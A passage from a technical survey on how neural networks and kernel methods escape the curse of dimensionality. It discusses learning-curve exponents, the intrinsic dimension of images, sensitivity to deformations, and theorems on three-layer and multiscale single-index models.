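The theorem gives no saving for z³ − 3z. The function's lowest-degree part is the whole function, so an RFM finds the direction and predicts accurately at about the same number of examples, d³. For a single direction, the relevant degree is the information exponent. The theorem explains why an RFM beats a fixed kernel, but methods that transform the labels can find a direction from far fewer examples.

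The theorem also requires that no single input variable dominate the index space. This matters for inputs of ±1 because, if u·x is x₁, then z² is always 1 and any quadratic part of the target disappears. Zhu and colleagues ran simulations that broke this condition, using directions with only about 4 non-zero entries out of 100, and conclude from their experiments that recovery works more widely than the proof guarantees.

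They prove that the first update of M stretches the inputs along the index space, but only conjecture how much this helps the next fit. Their formula replaces d with an effective dimension of about d^(7/8) at the most favourable sample sizes. For d = 100 this is about 56, which would be a modest gain from one round. In their simulations with d = 100, both the error and the estimated directions improved substantially over five rounds.

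### Learning curves on images

The curse of dimensionality is mild for tables with few columns, so images are a better test of how networks avoid it. A learning curve, which plots test error against the number of training examples n, often looks like a power law, n^(−β). Halving the error then takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. If we assume only that the target has a bounded slope, β can be as small as about 1/d, where d is the number of input dimensions. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so halving the error could take about 2^3072 times as much data.

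Measured learning curves are far steeper. The kernel figures below come from *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019). The network figures come from *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022), which cites earlier work for the ImageNet value.

| Images | Method | β | Extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Kernel | about 0.1 | 1,000 times |
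| MNIST digits | Kernel | about 0.4 | 6 times |
| ImageNet photographs | Residual networks | 0.35 | 7 times |
| Plants, automatically labelled | Neural network | 0.62 | 3 times |

Kernels with fixed features also avoid the curse of dimensionality on these data, so a steep learning curve isn't evidence that a method has learned features. The exponents were the same for Gaussian and Laplace kernels, and the researchers predicted them fairly well (0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10) from the smoothness and dimension of the data. The images and their labels therefore explain much of why these methods avoid the curse.

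If networks gained their advantage by lowering the dimension of the problem, Stone's formula suggests that their error curves should be steeper than those of other methods, as well as lower. Comparisons among networks show little sign of this. According to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), better architectures and optimisers lower the error at every sample size but leave the exponent for a given domain unchanged. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026), nine methods on eight tabular data sets had similar exponents within most data sets. Fitting one exponent for all the methods on a data set, instead of one for each method, lowered the fit's R² by less than 0.01 on seven of the eight.

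These comparisons can't settle the matter. The networks in the 2017 study presumably all learned features, so a shared exponent doesn't show how a method without learned features would perform. The exponents are also uncertain, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) cautions that a power law is only a good candidate without statistical tests against other curves.

### A curved set is not a subspace

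Images could be easy to learn because they vary in few ways. The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of variables needed to describe its points. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from the distances between neighbouring images. In a space of m dimensions, the number of points within distance t grows like t^m, so for large m the nearest neighbours are all at almost the same distance. If the three nearest neighbours of an image are at distances 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08, the estimated dimension is the inverse of the average of log(1.08/1.00) and log(1.08/1.04), which is about 17.

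| Data set | Pixel values per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

The ranges come from using between 3 and 20 neighbours. Pope and colleagues then tested whether this dimension affects learning. They used an image generator to produce pictures of two dog breeds and varied how many of its 128 inputs were free to vary. A residual network needed more examples to reach a given error when more inputs were free. Changing the image size from 16 to 256 pixels a side had little or no effect, but this is limited evidence because resizing mostly adds or removes near-copies of existing pixels. Real image datasets with higher estimated dimension were generally harder to learn, with some exceptions at small sample sizes.

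Intrinsic dimension can't be the whole explanation. In the doctoral thesis *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, Petrini (2023) points out that covering a space of about 50 dimensions takes on the order of e^50 examples, or more than 10^20, while ImageNet has about 10^7. Petrini also warns that estimates of intrinsic dimension assume the data lie on a smooth surface, which a finite set of images can't confirm.

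A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't mean that the images lie near a low-dimensional subspace. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) gives the example of a curved surface in three-dimensional space. Two coordinates locate any point on it, but no plane contains the whole surface.

The gap can be much larger. For example, each image might be a row of 100 pixels, all black except for one white pixel. A single number, the position of the white pixel, describes each image, but the vectors for different positions are perpendicular, so the 100 images span all 100 dimensions. The sum of the pixel values weighted by 1, 2, 3 and so on is a linear feature that gives the position, but it is sensitive to noise. If every pixel has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and white counts as 1, the weighted sum is off by about 29 positions even after centring the weights, which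 is as large as the spread of the positions. Picking out the brightest pixel, a nonlinear operation, still gives the right position almost every time.

### Small deformations

Moving or slightly warping an object seldom changes what it is. Some theorists believe that deep networks avoid the curse of dimensionality by becoming insensitive to small diffeomorphisms, which are smooth, reversible warps. A network insensitive to them would have much less to learn.

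This differs from the insensitivity in an index model, where the target is constant along fixed directions of the input. When the white pixel moves from position 3 to position 4, pixel 3 falls by 1 and pixel 4 rises by 1. A predictor that is constant along this direction gives pixels 3 and 4 the same weight in all its linear features. If it is constant along the directions of all such moves, all 100 weights in each feature are equal, so it can depend only on the total brightness. The star in the corner of the plane and truck images worked as a linear feature because it was always in the same place.

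Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, measured sensitivity to warps with the ratio

R is the average squared change in the output when the image is warped, divided by the average squared change when random noise of the same size is added to the image.

The warps shift each pixel by about one pixel on average. In earlier experiments, the architectures that performed best on images were those whose outputs varied most smoothly under such warps.

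### When learned features hurt

Fully connected networks have no built-in tolerance for warped images. Petrini and colleagues found that these networks predicted better on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the kernel regime than when they learned features. The researchers attribute this to the learned features being too sparse.

They compare the function with the smallest F1 norm among those that fit the training data, which represents the extreme of feature learning, with the opposite extreme, regression with the kernel of a very wide network. The smallest-norm function generally needs no more neurons than there are training examples. This helps if the target depends on a few directions, but hurts if the target needs neurons pointing in every direction. The simplest target of the second kind is the constant 1 on a circle, for a network whose neurons have no shifts. Evenly spread neurons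 reproduce it exactly, but with 8 examples the smallest-norm fit uses at most 8 neurons and ripples between the examples.

For smooth random targets on a sphere in d dimensions, they predict that the squared error falls like n^(−β), with

- β = min(2d, 2ν)/(d − 1) for the kernel,
- β = min(d + 2, 2ν)/(d − 1) for feature learning,

where ν measures the smoothness of the target, roughly the number of its derivatives. For d = 5 and a very smooth target, β is 2.5 for the kernel and 1.75 for feature learning. Ten times as much data then divides the error by about 320 and 56, respectively. The derivation isn't fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with it.

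This argument can explain a difference between the two methods only for very smooth targets, because their exponents differ only if ν exceeds (d + 2)/2, which is 51 for d = 100. For rougher targets both methods have β = 2ν/(d − 1), so the curse of dimensionality affects them equally. The random targets also have no irrelevant directions, so this setting leaves out the case in which feature learning helps most.

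The evidence from images is more direct. When fully connected networks learned features on CIFAR-10, their neurons gathered in a few directions. On all three image data sets, R was consistently lower in the kernel regime. Learning linear features helped the networks somewhat by making them less sensitive to uninformative pixels at the edges of the images, but they still did worse overall than networks in the kernel regime. Petrini and colleagues present the loss of smoothness as only a plausible cause, because they measured R and test error together but did not change one to see its effect on the other.

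These results concern fully connected networks, and feature learning has the opposite effect in convolutional ones. Petrini and colleagues note that the best architectures are sensitive to warps before training and become less so as they learn features. They say that the success of feature learning in modern architectures still lacks a sufficient explanation. The theory of two-layer fully connected networks therefore describes the kind of network in which learning features can be a disadvantage on images.

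### Quadratic features and a third layer

Some targets require a feature that isn't a weighted sum of the inputs. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, study f(x) = g(xᵀAx), where A is a symmetric matrix with no dominant eigenvalue. The target depends only on the quadratic feature xᵀAx, which can involve all d directions, so there is no small index space. If g is a polynomial of degree p, then f has degree 2p, and a kernel method needs about d^(2p) examples.

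The network has a random first layer that stays fixed. Write h(x) for the outputs of that layer. Training resembles the one-step algorithm for two-layer networks, except that the gradient step changes the second layer. The step turns the weights of each second-layer neuron towards the average of y·h(x). The neuron's input for a new example x′ is then proportional to

φ(x′) = E[y·h(x)·h(x′)],

which is an average of the labels, weighted by how similar each x is to x′. This averaging shrinks the degree-k part of the target by a factor of about d^k. After removing the mean, the quadratic part is the largest that remains. When no eigenvalue of A dominates, xᵀAx is nearly Gaussian for large d, and an approximate version of Stein's lemma shows that the quadratic part is close to E[g′(z)]·xᵀAx. The second layer therefore computes the hidden feature, and the output layer fits g as a curve in one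 variable.

The theorem requires about d² examples if the first layer's activation has no constant or linear part, and about d⁴ otherwise. For d = 100 and p = 3, that is 10^4 or 10^8 examples, compared with 10^12 for a kernel, ignoring constant factors. The matrix A has about d²/2 free entries, so any method should need about d² examples. But even in the best case, the error bound contains a term of about d^(−1/6), which is 0.46 for d = 100, so the theorem guarantees a small error only when d is very large.

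Nichani and colleagues also prove that two-layer networks can't efficiently replace three-layer networks for some of these targets. One such target is max(0, xᵀAx) minus its average, where half of A's eigenvalues are 1/√d and half are −1/√d. The three-layer network achieves an error that shrinks like d^(−1/6). To match that, a two-layer network needs a width or a largest weight that grows faster than any power of d. For a fixed error, the lower bound on width or weight size grows only like a power of d.

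The three-layer network arguably does learn a linear feature, but the feature is linear in the first layer's outputs, h(x), and quadratic in x. Each second-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of h(x), and training turns the weight vectors of all these neurons towards the same direction, as in a single-index model.

### Single-index models stacked on top of each other

Two papers from 2026 extend this idea to networks in which every layer learns a linear feature of its own input. With two stages, the input is a d-by-d array, viewed as d patches of d pixels each. The target function takes a weighted sum of each patch, using the same weights β for every patch, and applies a nonlinear function φ to each result. It then takes a weighted sum of the d results, with weights θ, and applies φ again. With K stages, the input has d^K values and the target has K hidden directions, each with d entries.

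For K = 2 and d = 100, the target depends on 100 linear features, one per patch, of 10,000 variables. That is too many features for the theory of small index spaces, even though the target has only 200 unknown weights. If only a few entries of θ were non-zero, the target would depend on only a few patches and would be an ordinary multi-index model.

Bruna (2026), in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, proves that shallow networks can't represent such targets efficiently, under conditions on φ that give the target a slowly shrinking tail of high-degree terms. To reach a squared error of ε, they need at least a power of d neurons, and the exponent grows without limit as ε shrinks. More data or longer training can't overcome this bound, because it limits what a network of a given size can represent.

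Bruna also shows that gradient descent can find all K directions while training all the layers at once. If it starts from favourable random weights, it needs about d^(K−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. The probability of such a start doesn't shrink as d grows. For d = 30 and K = 3, that is about 900 examples for inputs with 27,000 variables. A method that treated the input as a plain list would need at least about 27,000 examples to find even one unrestricted direction. Gradient descent needs fewer here because each example contains many patches that all carry information about the same weights.

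That proof uses the correlation between the network's output and the target instead of the squared error. With the squared error and more than two stages, changes in the network's average squared output outweigh the signal early in training, as they can for a single neuron whose inputs have uneven variances. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Dai and Bruna, 2026) shows that the squared error works for two stages. From a random start, gradient descent reaches a constant overlap with both directions after about d·(log d)² examples, or roughly 2,000 for d = 100, ignoring constants.

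Both results require φ to have a non-zero average slope, so that each stage has information exponent 1. In the simulations by Dai and Bruna, gradient descent failed when the exponent was higher. Both results also assume that the trained network has the same patches and the same φ as the target, and only one weight vector per layer. Neither theorem covers practical convolutional networks, which have overlapping patches and many weight vectors per layer.
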